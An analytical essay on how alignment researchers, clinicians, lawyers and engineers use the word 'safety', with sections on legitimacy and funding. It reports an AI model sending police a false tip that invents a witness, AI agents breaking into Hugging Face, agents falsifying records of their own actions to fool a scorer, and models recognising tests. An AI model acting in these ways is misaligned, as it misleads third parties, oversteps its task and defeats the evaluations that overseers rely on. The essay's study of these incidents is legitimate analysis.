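On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was running an automated test in which it invented and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one had a tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

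The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator acted on it. Anthropic said in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the impact. But they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

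According to the dates the police gave, the delay was closer to three months. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. Noticing the tip sooner would have required better monitoring, but Anthropic could have shortened the nine days simply by deciding to call earlier.

An engineer would call this a near miss because the police's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, prevented the harm. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. Hospitals also record near misses, so a clinician would probably sympathise with the police even though no patient was involved.

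Whether the tip was an alignment failure is less clear. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviours it disclosed as forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip does not obviously fit that description, because no instruction blocked the model. It looks more like the model interpreted loose instructions carelessly, though it should not have invented a witness to a murder even without a rule against it. By most definitions, this gap between what Anthropic wrote and what it wanted is a small alignment failure, but it does not suggest a hidden goal.

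### A model that suspects a test

Suppose a model passes all 1,000 of a company's safety tests, but in 900 of them its written reasoning mentions that this might be a test.

1,000 passes would rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%, by the same arithmetic as for a valve that opens in every test. If the company discounts the 900 tests that the model may have recognised as tests, the remaining 100 passes rule out only a rate above about 3%. Even those 100 are doubtful, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

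Wijk and colleagues provide current evidence that agents think about the people or programs grading them. At least 20% of the agents in their transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified parts of it, though only in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than humans.

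Those agents knew from their assignment that they were taking a test, and they cheated to get a better score on a hacking task. That is somewhat different from pretending to be harmless to pass a safety test, which nobody showed they would do. They also seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, which is partly why investigators could reconstruct what happened. But an agent that works out what its grader will look at has much of the skill it would need to pretend to be harmless.

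### The verdicts side by side

| | Sepsis alert | Hugging Face break-in | False police tip | Model that suspects a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment researchers | Aligned, but not good enough at its job | Unsafe: the agents pursued goals that nobody intended | A small failure, more worrying in a more capable agent | Not shown to be safe |
| Clinicians | Unsafe in this hospital | Outside patient safety, unless agents reach systems that hospitals rely on | No patient at risk, but a near miss to report | Undecided until a monitored pilot |
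| Lawyers | Depends on what the hospital checked and who answers for the misses | Unsafe, if California proves its allegations | Unsafe: false information to police, and late notice | Usable if a person checks its work and the company is honest about the tests |
| Scientists | Unreliable: the 95% did not carry over | Unreliable as a test of hacking skill; not misuse, since no person directed the attack | A false record that a filter caught | The passes are weak evidence |
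| Safety engineers | Unsafe until someone tests it in this setting | Unsafe: the barriers failed against a known hazard | Unsafe: only an outsider's filter prevented harm | No convincing safety case |
| Security professionals | Not a security problem | A breach, whatever the motive | Minor abuse of a public form | A possible insider threat |

Of the four cases, only the sepsis alert would probably kill people this year, yet it would trouble alignment researchers least. The model that identifies a likely test has hurt nobody, and a lawyer who checks every line of its work might use it tomorrow.

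### Disagreements about a word

To test whether a disagreement is only verbal, the two sides can describe the case again without saying "safe" or "safety". If they then agree on what happened, what is likely to happen next and what people should do, they were arguing only about the word.

The clinician and the alignment researcher pass this test on the sepsis alert. Both can accept that the alert misses 40 patients, that it is designed to detect the right thing, and that the hospital should retest it before relying on it. The clinician calls the missed cases a safety problem and the alignment researcher calls them a competence problem, but both would respond in the same way.

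Much of the argument over the false tip disappears in the same way. Anthropic could accept both descriptions, because "minimal impact" describes the consequences and "unacceptable" was the police's word for the delay. People might still disagree about how quickly a company must report an incident that did no damage, and that disagreement is worth having because it affects what the company does next time.

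Sometimes the test shows that a dispute that seems to be about words might be about facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. Both statements can be true if the Attorney General's office means that the model got loose, but one of them is wrong if it means that OpenAI offered the model to customers.

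A security professional calls the break-in a "breach", and an alignment researcher calls it "misalignment". They too could accept the same account of what the agents did, but they might still spend next year's budget differently, so they disagree about more than which word to use.

### Disagreements about the world

They disagree partly about where the failure arises. Suppose agents try to break out in 100 of 10,000 test runs, and the barriers fail against two of those attempts. Halving either the rate of attempts or the barriers' failure rate would prevent one of the two escapes, so neither the agents nor the barriers are the sole cause.

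The disagreement is about which of those numbers people can keep low. If the next model is three times as good at getting past the same barriers, two escapes become six. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An engineer could answer that nobody has a dependable way to stop agents from trying, but a company can disconnect its tests from the internet today. After the false tip, Anthropic disconnected its internal tests and said it was also changing Claude's training. Doing both is sensible if you don't know which measure will work.

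The evidence from the break-in is inconclusive. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, which suggests that the willingness to attack was common. But these agents had already found a board largely devoted to cheating, so they were hardly typical. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, though some may never have found it.

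The groups also differ in how far ahead they look. Judged by its known damage to Hugging Face's customers, the break-in was a modest security incident. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. That view makes sense only if the reader cares about what later agents could do. Looking ahead changes little for the sepsis alert, because a better version would find more cases and would be no more likely to attack anyone.

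Lawyers are harder to place than their definition implies. Most professional discipline deals with things a lawyer has already done. But Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI behaves in future, and the complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is how an alignment researcher might also describe the danger. The clinician waiting for results from the ward is looking less far ahead than the lawyer, which is probably right for most hospital software.

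The disagreement over evidence is the hardest to resolve, because each group can consider the others' best evidence irrelevant. Hugging Face thought the agents that broke in were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters little to a customer whose data the agents took, but it matters a lot to an alignment researcher. A company can stop an agent that is looking for answers by hiding them better, but an agent that studies its grader may learn to make cheating look legitimate.

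Written reasoning is also weak evidence. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Outcomes are easier to verify. If a scribe leaves out allergies only when nobody is testing it, a hospital that keeps checking real notes will eventually notice, whatever the model wrote about tests. This is a good argument for the clinicians' approach when harms are frequent and small enough to survive, but not when a model behaves well until it has a chance to do something irreversible.

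Another question is who is responsible. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." OpenAI's spokesperson replied in the vocabulary of alignment, citing the company's efforts to address "misaligned model activity" and complaining that the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

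Some of this disagreement is again about words. Explaining why the agents attacked does not excuse the company that ran them. An alignment researcher can accept everything Wijk and colleagues found about the agents' motives and still want OpenAI to lose in court.

The remaining disagreement is about what a company owes the public when nobody knows how to build an agent that reliably stops at the limits of its task. Bonta's rule is "Don’t do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." OpenAI points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Many alignment researchers would side with Bonta, so this dispute is more between a regulator and a company than between lawyers and alignment researchers.

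Responsibility is harder to assign for the sepsis alert, because it can miss patients without anyone having behaved badly. The maker may have reported its 95% honestly, the hospital may have bought an approved product, and the doctor may have followed the alert as instructed. The doctor could still be blamed for the 30 extra missed patients, much as the nurse in the insulin pump study expected to be the one explaining a death to a coroner. A lawyer can work out afterwards who pays, but an engineer would want a named person made responsible, before the first patient arrives, for rerunning the test whenever the alert moves to a new hospital.

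## Whether the mismatch weakens the legitimacy of alignment work

A field has legitimacy if other people accept its right to set priorities and give advice. This depends on the audience as well as the field, so alignment researchers could be right about every danger and still lack legitimacy. They need this acceptance more than most professions do, because nobody elects them and the law doesn't license them as it does doctors and lawyers.

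Some critics think the word "safety" has won the field more acceptance than it deserves. Pieced together from several writers, their argument is:

1. The word "safety" promises protection from harm in general.
2. The field called AI safety works mainly on a narrower set of harms.
3. The field gains authority from the broad promise.
4. So some of its authority is unearned.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) comes close to the first half of this. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model tells two categories apart.) The paper applies Ralph Nader's criticism of American carmakers to the AI industry and argues that AI safety should focus on the harms people suffer now, especially in marginalised communities.

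### What the word promises

The idea that "safety" covers harm in general is fairly new. Fearnley and Habli argue that the word has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. People later applied it to single incidents, a milder case (vertical creep), and to the mistreatment of adults at work, a different kind of case (horizontal creep).

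Fearnley and Habli start from the safety engineers' definition, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. They say people who discuss AI safety have added two new kinds of harm, systemic injustice and existential risk. People have also added damage to emotional wellbeing, which is usually milder than the injuries engineers had in mind.

If so, "safety" did not originally mean protection from every harm. An engineer who certified a bridge did not promise that it would serve poor neighbourhoods. The first premise therefore depends on what people have said about AI in the past few years, and Fearnley and Habli have good examples of this. Britain's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and effects on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit listed societal harms alongside misuse and loss of control. Anyone who learned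 the term from these documents could reasonably expect the field to work on discrimination.

Fearnley and Habli chose texts to illustrate their argument rather than counting uses in a large collection, so they show that the broad meaning exists but not how common it is. They also mostly compare the engineers' definition with what other people say about AI. The contrast could therefore reflect a difference between communities rather than a change over time, as a footnote in their paper partly acknowledges. Extinction fits awkwardly among the new kinds of harm, since safety engineers have always wanted most to prevent death. Permanent loss of control without any deaths is a better example.

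Their history also poses a problem for the critics, because bias and AI takeover are both recent additions to what "safety" covers. Some people dislike how much the term now includes. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli think the broader meaning can lead people to look for more kinds of harm and to state which ones a safety case covers. But they think it can also make "safetywashing" easier, where someone presents an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. They don't say whether the change is good overall.

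No study appears to have asked the public, or any profession, what they expect from someone who works on "AI safety", so the first premise is plausible but untested.

### One word, several communities

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American policy documents. Under the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, systems should be safe in ordinary use, and discrimination counts as a harm. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed, was mainly meant to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or huge financial damage. An AI that rejected every female job applicant but could not help anyone make a weapon would fail the Blueprint's standard but pass SB 1047's.

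Wang calls AI safety a boundary object, meaning something several communities can work with even though each understands it differently. This can be useful. The White House's 2023 executive order on AI used "safety" for everything from civil rights to biosecurity, so people with very different priorities could contribute to one policy.

Sharing the word "safety" can also hide a choice about what it covers and whom it protects. Wang points out that American export controls on chips are mostly about competition with China, but come to be seen as a safety measure once people talk about an AI cold war. At the 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes Harris to be asking whose safety the conference was about.

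The shared word misleads people only if they don't know they disagree about its meaning. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) draws this distinction for psychological terms in AI governance. Groups that share a genuine boundary object cooperate knowing that they interpret the term differently, while groups that share a "counterfeit" one each believe the other interprets it the same way.

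The word "safety" may or may not mislead a hospital manager about what an AI company's safety case covers. A manager who knows what it leaves out will ask for another safety case, but one who doesn't will rely on a promise nobody made. The critics' third premise holds only if the manager doesn't know, because a company can't gain authority from a promise that the listener knows it never made.

AI specialists are probably more like the first manager, since many know that the field has no agreed definition. Clinicians and lawyers who have never met an alignment researcher seem more like the second, but this is a guess. Wang's evidence is a few policy documents and a speech, which can't show how anyone understood them.

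### What the field works on

The second premise has much better evidence, from two large studies of research papers. Both are about AI researchers, not outside professionals, so they can show what a doctor or lawyer would find in the field but not whether they would mind it.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, examines 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy, mostly from systems already in use). Roytburg and Miller used lists of keywords, and then a language model, to select them from 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the selected papers matched keywords from both lists, and 83.1% of collaborations between co-authors were within either safety or ethics. If the two groups had chosen co-authors at random, the second figure would have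 been about 50%.

The split is less complete than this suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% used keywords from both lists. The 83.1% figure seems either to exclude these people or to assign each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller report separate rates for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%), which combine to exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups.

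They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors account for 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from the shape of the whole network, not the division between safety and ethics. Their result on distance is more convincing. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% expected by chance.

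Co-authorship doesn't show what researchers work on. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the content of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with that of 1,780 safety papers drawn from an earlier review and from a list of labs and individual researchers. The collection ends in July 2025. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories.

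The safety papers most often dealt with badly specified systems, including models that fit one dataset too closely and benchmarks that measure the wrong thing. The most common remedy was making models more robust to unusual inputs and attacks. A hospital whose sepsis alert fails on new patients could use some of this work. But research on understanding and reducing bias was largely missing, as were participatory methods, which involve the people a system affects. The ethics papers covered AI's current effects on working conditions and the environment much more extensively.

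The second premise is right about bias, work and the environment, but wrong if it means that safety researchers study little except extinction. The lack of participatory methods may damage the field's legitimacy more than its choice of topics does. Under Habli's definition of AI safety, the people who bear a risk help decide whether it is acceptable, so a field that rarely consults them has a weak claim to decide for them.

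Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, where alignment researchers publish much of their work, so the field may look less concerned with catastrophe than it is. They also left out safety papers about a single application, such as electrical grids. Outside professionals would probably find those papers most useful, so omitting them makes the field look more remote from practice.

The two literatures have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. If that continues, the second premise will become less true. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may simply be making all scientific prose sound alike.

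### Where the authority comes from

If the field gets its authority from the broad promise, it should lose some of that authority when people learn how narrow the work is. Nobody seems to have tested this. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, which offered a rough opportunity, but no study appears to have compared how officials regarded the institute's advice before and after. The new name may be no clearer, since *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes "AI security" among the terms that different communities interpret differently.

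The closest evidence comes from *What is Safety?* (2026), in which De, Lima and Zou studied how AI companies write about safety. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "safety", and collected 75 documents by July 2025. They then used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language creates and supports power.

The companies did make the broad promise, since they listed risks ranging from bias to human extinction. They said they shared responsibility with users and governments, but left unclear who would be held responsible for actual harm, which is the first thing a lawyer would want to know.

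The companies' claims to authority relied mostly on technical expertise, ethical commitments and formal committees. OpenAI's charter says that the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence on society. By this reasoning, a company must build the dangerous technology to be qualified to manage it. Google argued that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the vast majority of cases. *The Conscience Fallacy* similarly criticizes developers' safety frameworks for enforcing limits that the developers set themselves, when safety depends on how much risk society will tolerate.

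De and colleagues found responsibility and accountability to be major themes, which is unsurprising because both words were among their seven search terms. They also studied what the companies write, not whether readers believe it. They cite the sociologist Max Weber's definition of authority as legitimate power that other people accept. By that definition, company documents cannot show that the companies have authority.

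The alignment field also includes many researchers who work outside the companies, some of whom are among the companies' harshest critics. Researchers who do work at a company may lend credibility to its broad promise without having made that promise themselves.

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) suggests sources of authority other than a broad promise. It treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of experts with a recognised claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Such a community is more persuasive if it has access to decision-makers and respected data, and if it joins the debate early enough to influence the terms. But the paper is about AI researchers in general, and few people doubt that they understand AI. Alignment researchers also claim to know something about systems that don't exist yet, a claim that is easier to dispute.

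In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe four ways the AI safety community developed and spread its ideas: online community-building (including career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Drawing on their work, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and has a lot of influence on policy for its size. It proposes that researchers earn this influence by publishing their materials and letting outsiders check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's drawbacks but perhaps also some of its strengths.

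These accounts suggest that some of the field's authority could be unearned, though the word "safety" has little to do with it. If members of a close-knit group mostly vouch for one another, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the group deserves its reputation. Outside scrutiny would help them judge, but renaming the field would not.

The third premise therefore looks like the weakest. Even if it were true, the conclusion would apply only to some of the field's advice. Suppose a health ministry invites six "AI safety experts" to advise it on AI scribes, and five of them study deceptive models. Those five have some special authority on whether a future AI agent might hide its mistakes from the hospital, but none on how often scribes leave out allergies. They could solve most of the problem by telling the ministry which question they can answer.

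### The dispute over a 5% chance of extinction

Alignment researchers often defend their field by pointing out that other AI researchers are worried too. The best-known evidence, and the source of the 5% median that McLean cites, is a 2023 survey by the research organisation AI Impacts. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded.

The survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked each respondent one of three versions, chosen at random, of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Respondents gave the probability that this would be caused by future AI advances, by people's inability to control AI, or by AI advances within 100 years. The median was 10% for one version and 5% for the other two. The paper says that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending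 on the version, gave a probability "greater than" 10%. It must mean 10% or more, because no median was higher than 10% and at most half of the answers to a version can be above its median.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the survey. Some of its funding came from organisations that promote effective altruism, so critics suspected that the movement had influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, refused to take part because many of the questions were written from the perspective of people worried about extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics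 researcher, complained that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, the two that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used for their ethics papers.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit in protest. Respondents who had given little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so the enthusiasts did not produce the result. Grace says that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders. Much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each, to reduce bias in who replied.

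This is a good answer to the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the sample. The survey's 15% response rate is also well above the roughly 4% for the University College London survey, in which few respondents named extinction as their main worry. Still, about 17,000 people did not reply, and their views are unknown.

Grace's answer on funding is less convincing. A funder can influence a field just by choosing whom to support, without anybody changing a result to please it. A researcher who considers extinction a distraction would probably not have designed this survey. (Severin Field's survey of AI experts is open to a similar suspicion, since Field ran it during a Cambridge AI fellowship that also paid for it.)

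Dietterich also said that respondents were guessing instead of carefully analysing the risk, and Grace mostly agrees. Experts' answers change with the wording of the question, and it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. AI Impacts mentions another study in which a group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when researchers showed them examples of rare events and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this would happen in most surveys.

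The survey refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously, which is Grace's main use of it, but it can't show that those who do are right. Alignment researchers should also be careful how they use it, because a standard reply to computer scientists who dismiss the risk is that they "are not automatically AI Safety experts" (*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, 2023). Anyone who accepts that reply has the same reason to discount the survey's 5% figure.

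### Replies on the field's behalf

Specialised fields need narrow aims, and a narrow aim may help with legitimacy, because people can more easily accept advice if they know where the adviser's expertise ends. The need for narrow aims doesn't justify the broad name, however. Fearnley and Habli ask researchers to state what they mean by "safety", which would take very little effort.

Another reply is that not knowing an argument doesn't refute it. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, so their doubts about catastrophe are weak evidence against that argument. This is right about whether the argument is true, but legitimacy depends on whether people accept the argument, and they can't if they have never heard it.

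Professionals outside AI could accept alignment work on trust, without understanding it. Patients trust surgeons this way, partly because surgeons are licensed and have treated other patients. Alignment researchers have no licences, and they can't point to catastrophes they have prevented, because nobody can tell whether a catastrophe that didn't happen would have happened without their work. They can build a track record on smaller things, such as predicting how the next generation of models will misbehave.

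The surveys of AI researchers, the company documents and the collections of research papers are also old, all dating from before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in was roughly what alignment researchers had been warning about, so a professional who found the warnings far-fetched in 2024 may take them more seriously now. Another might notice that OpenAI employs alignment researchers and ask what good they did. The break-in could have moved opinion in either direction, and the older surveys can't show which.

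### Whether professionals trust alignment researchers

There appears to be no published study of whether clinicians, lawyers or scientists trust alignment researchers. Nearly all existing studies of trust are about tools.

*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) comes closest, with a survey of clinicians about AI agents that could prescribe drugs without a physician reviewing each decision. In the optional last question, clinicians could name issues that the AI community isn't adequately addressing. They could use it to criticise AI researchers, but "the AI community" also includes the companies that sell the products. A question about what people have neglected will also attract mostly complaints.

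*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students about their experience of hallucinations, how often they checked AI output, and liability. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) reports on 15 researchers who thought aloud about using AI in their work. Eleven of them found that they had to keep re-establishing their trust by checking the output.

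How much professionals trust an AI tool is a poor guide to how much they trust the field of alignment. A lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing cases might welcome the people who warn about AI, or might distrust them along with the people who built the chatbot.

An experiment could fill much of this gap fairly cheaply. Researchers could show 600 clinicians a list of experts and ask which should advise the government on an AI scribe that leaves out allergies, and which on an AI agent that escapes from a test. Half the clinicians would see "AI safety researchers" on the list and the other half "AI alignment researchers", with neither term explained. If more clinicians chose the safety researchers than the alignment researchers for the scribe, the word "safety" would be giving the field authority outside its speciality, as the critics say. An experiment of this size would probably detect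 a difference of 11 or 12 percentage points, but could easily miss a smaller one. The clinicians could then be asked what work they think AI safety or alignment researchers do.

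## How the mismatch affects funding

Funders of "AI safety" mean different things by the term, so a proposal can fit one programme well and be ineligible for another. The funders' documents show these differences, but they don't show whether the confusion reduces funding for alignment research.

### What four funders offered to pay for

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on the work described in its *Request for Proposals: Technical AI Safety Research* (2025). It was mainly concerned about misaligned AI systems, which might "pursue goals that no one gave them". It listed 21 research areas and admitted that the list favoured topics its grant evaluators knew. People new to the field could apply, starting with a 300-word summary.

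The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits the fund to risks from misaligned systems. A panel assessed the full applications, but each funder could also score them by its own criteria.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used a meaning closer to the safety engineers'. In 2023 it opened a programme called *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. NSF said that safe systems must withstand extreme events and be monitored for unsafe behaviour. HigherGov's listing gives the programme's budget as $20 million and includes NSF's demand for "rigorous evidence" behind any claim of safety, from analysis backed by experiments, mathematical proof or both.

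The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the lead US agency for patient safety, used "safety" in the clinicians' sense. Its call for research, *Examining the Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Healthcare Safety*, invited studies of how new uses of AI affect patient safety and how to use AI safely in health care. When AHRQ's leaders promoted the call in *Healthcare's Next Technological Frontier* (2024), they treated bias and privacy as a separate challenge from making AI "safe for patients". Bias and safety still overlapped in the call, since applicants could also study whether AI makes care less safe for some groups than for others.

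| Programme | Money | What safety meant | Who could apply | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving, technical call | About $40 million; usually $50,000 to $5 million a grant | AI does not pursue goals that nobody gave it | Individuals and organisations, including newcomers | Its own staff |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £15 million, later £27 million; usually £50,000 to £1 million a grant | Misaligned AI does not endanger "collective security" | Universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide | An expert panel and the funders |
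| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | A system meets a precise safety specification, even in extreme events | Mainly US universities and nonprofits | Outside reviewers and NSF staff |
| AHRQ, healthcare safety call | Up to $1 million a project | AI does not harm patients in real care | US universities, nonprofits and public bodies | Peer reviewers and AHRQ staff |

All four have closed to new applications. The two alignment programmes don't represent every funder in the field. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy whose 2026 grants could reach $5 million or more, uses misalignment as a "unifying lens" but also covers models that fail in conditions unlike their training, as the sepsis alert did.

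### A study of nurses goes looking for money

Suppose a team wants $600,000 for a two-year study of how nurses catch errors in AI medication advice. Nurses on three wards use software that recommends doses. The researchers record which wrong doses the nurses correct, which ones they miss, and what made them suspicious.

AHRQ's call was a nearly perfect match. According to Granted AI's copy of the full text, the agency named medication management as an area where AI can improve safety and wanted research on how clinicians and AI work together. The team would have needed expertise in AI as well as in patient safety, quality assurance or human factors engineering, which studies how people use equipment. It would also have needed to work on real wards, because AHRQ was interested only in actual deployments. The agency would probably have rejected an experiment with invented patients, even though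 that would let researchers plant errors and count exactly how many the nurses caught.

A British team could not have led the study, because AHRQ did not accept applications from foreign institutions. Since 17 March 2026, American teams can't apply either, because AHRQ closed the call 14 months early without giving a reason (*Notice of Early Expiration of PA-24-261*, 2026).

In England, the team could try the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which funds research for the health service. Its Research for Patient Benefit programme pays up to £500,000 over three years. NIHR's 2026 call for nurses and midwives covers the "day-to-day practice of health service staff", so the study, which is about nurses, would qualify under any definition of "AI safety". The latest general round closed on 28 October, according to the British Dietetic Association's notice (2026), and a provider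 of NHS services in England had to administer the grant.

Coefficient Giving's technical call is a poor fit for the study as it stands. The software recommends wrong doses because it lacks information or has learned the wrong patterns, and nobody suspects it of having its own goals. But one of the call's 21 research areas was about AI systems that trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores. The team could therefore train a model to win the nurses' approval and test whether its wrong doses become harder to spot. The study would use the same nurses and drug charts, but it would now be about what a model learns from being graded, so a hospital would learn less from it about how to help its nurses.

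Coefficient Giving's other recent calls would not help much. *Request for Proposals: AI Governance*, which closed in January 2026, excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A separate call worth $10–30 million, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, covered effects on health and prosperity that fall short of catastrophe. It focused on preparing for a world that AI has drastically changed, and it excluded projects that use AI directly as a tool to improve health. Checking such a tool is not quite the same as using it, but the team would struggle to explain how a study of three wards today is relevant to a transformed world. Coefficient Giving still considers AI health tools through its regular grants.

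The Alignment Project might or might not fund a study of the errors nurses make when checking an AI's advice on insulin doses. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks how to stop AI systems from acting in ways that threaten "our collective security", which a wrong dose of insulin does not threaten. But when the institute announced the winners in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it described alignment research as work on AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. The study could fit this description because a nurse who checks an AI's advice is overseeing it. The institute also encouraged applicants who were unsure about the scope to apply, and the winners included economists and cognitive scientists, so a study of human error would probably not seem unusual. The decision might depend on which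 description the reviewer had in mind.

NSF would have wanted a guarantee about a system. Watching nurses doesn't produce one, but the study could supply a number the guarantee would need, which is the share of dangerous recommendations that nurses catch. Suppose the software recommends a dangerous dose once in 500 times. To guarantee that no more than one dangerous dose in 10,000 reaches a patient, an engineer would have to show that nurses catch at least 95% of them. If the proposal had included designing the software around that figure, it would have had a reasonable chance of funding. NSF's more recent work is less related to hospital care. In 2026 it joined DARPA, the US defence research agency, in a programme called AI Forge, for which NSF lists interpretability and control among the main challenges for national security.

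The definition of safety therefore strongly affects whether this team gets funded, but it isn't the only factor. At AHRQ and NIHR, where the study fits best, the obstacles are the team's country and the closing date. A bad fit doesn't always lead to rejection, because the team may rewrite the study, but then the original question goes unfunded.

### Do safety and ethics compete for the same money?

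Some people who work on AI ethics say that the focus on extinction takes attention and resources away from everything else. The science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, for example, complained in 2024 that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". Häggström (2026) answers in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* that the perceived conflict over a fixed pool of attention and resources rests "mostly on misunderstandings".

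Häggström explains in the 2024 preprint of the chapter that the pool may not be fixed, because publicity for one field can make people care more about AI's effects in general, and some of the new money may go to the other field. Suppose the two fields together receive $100 million a year, of which ethics gets $40 million. If the total is fixed and safety gains $20 million, ethics loses half its budget. If the publicity raises the total to $150 million, ethics would receive $45 million even if its share fell from 40% to 30%. In the second case, ethicists could truthfully say they were losing ground, even though alignment researchers had taken no money from them.

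Häggström cites two early studies. Erich Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023, after open letters about extinction made headlines that spring. ChatGPT was also spreading at the time, which could have raised interest in both AI ethics and AI safety. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with the problems that AI ethics studies. But participants only had to state their support, and did not have to divide a budget.

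Häggström admits that neither study is conclusive and that the question remains open. This is a good reply to anyone who is certain that alignment research hurts AI ethics, but it falls short of showing that the ethicists have misunderstood anything. Häggström also observes that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. That could mean the ethicists are mistaken, but it is also what we would expect if they were the ones losing money. (Häggström, who has worked in both fields, is open about being closer to AI safety.)

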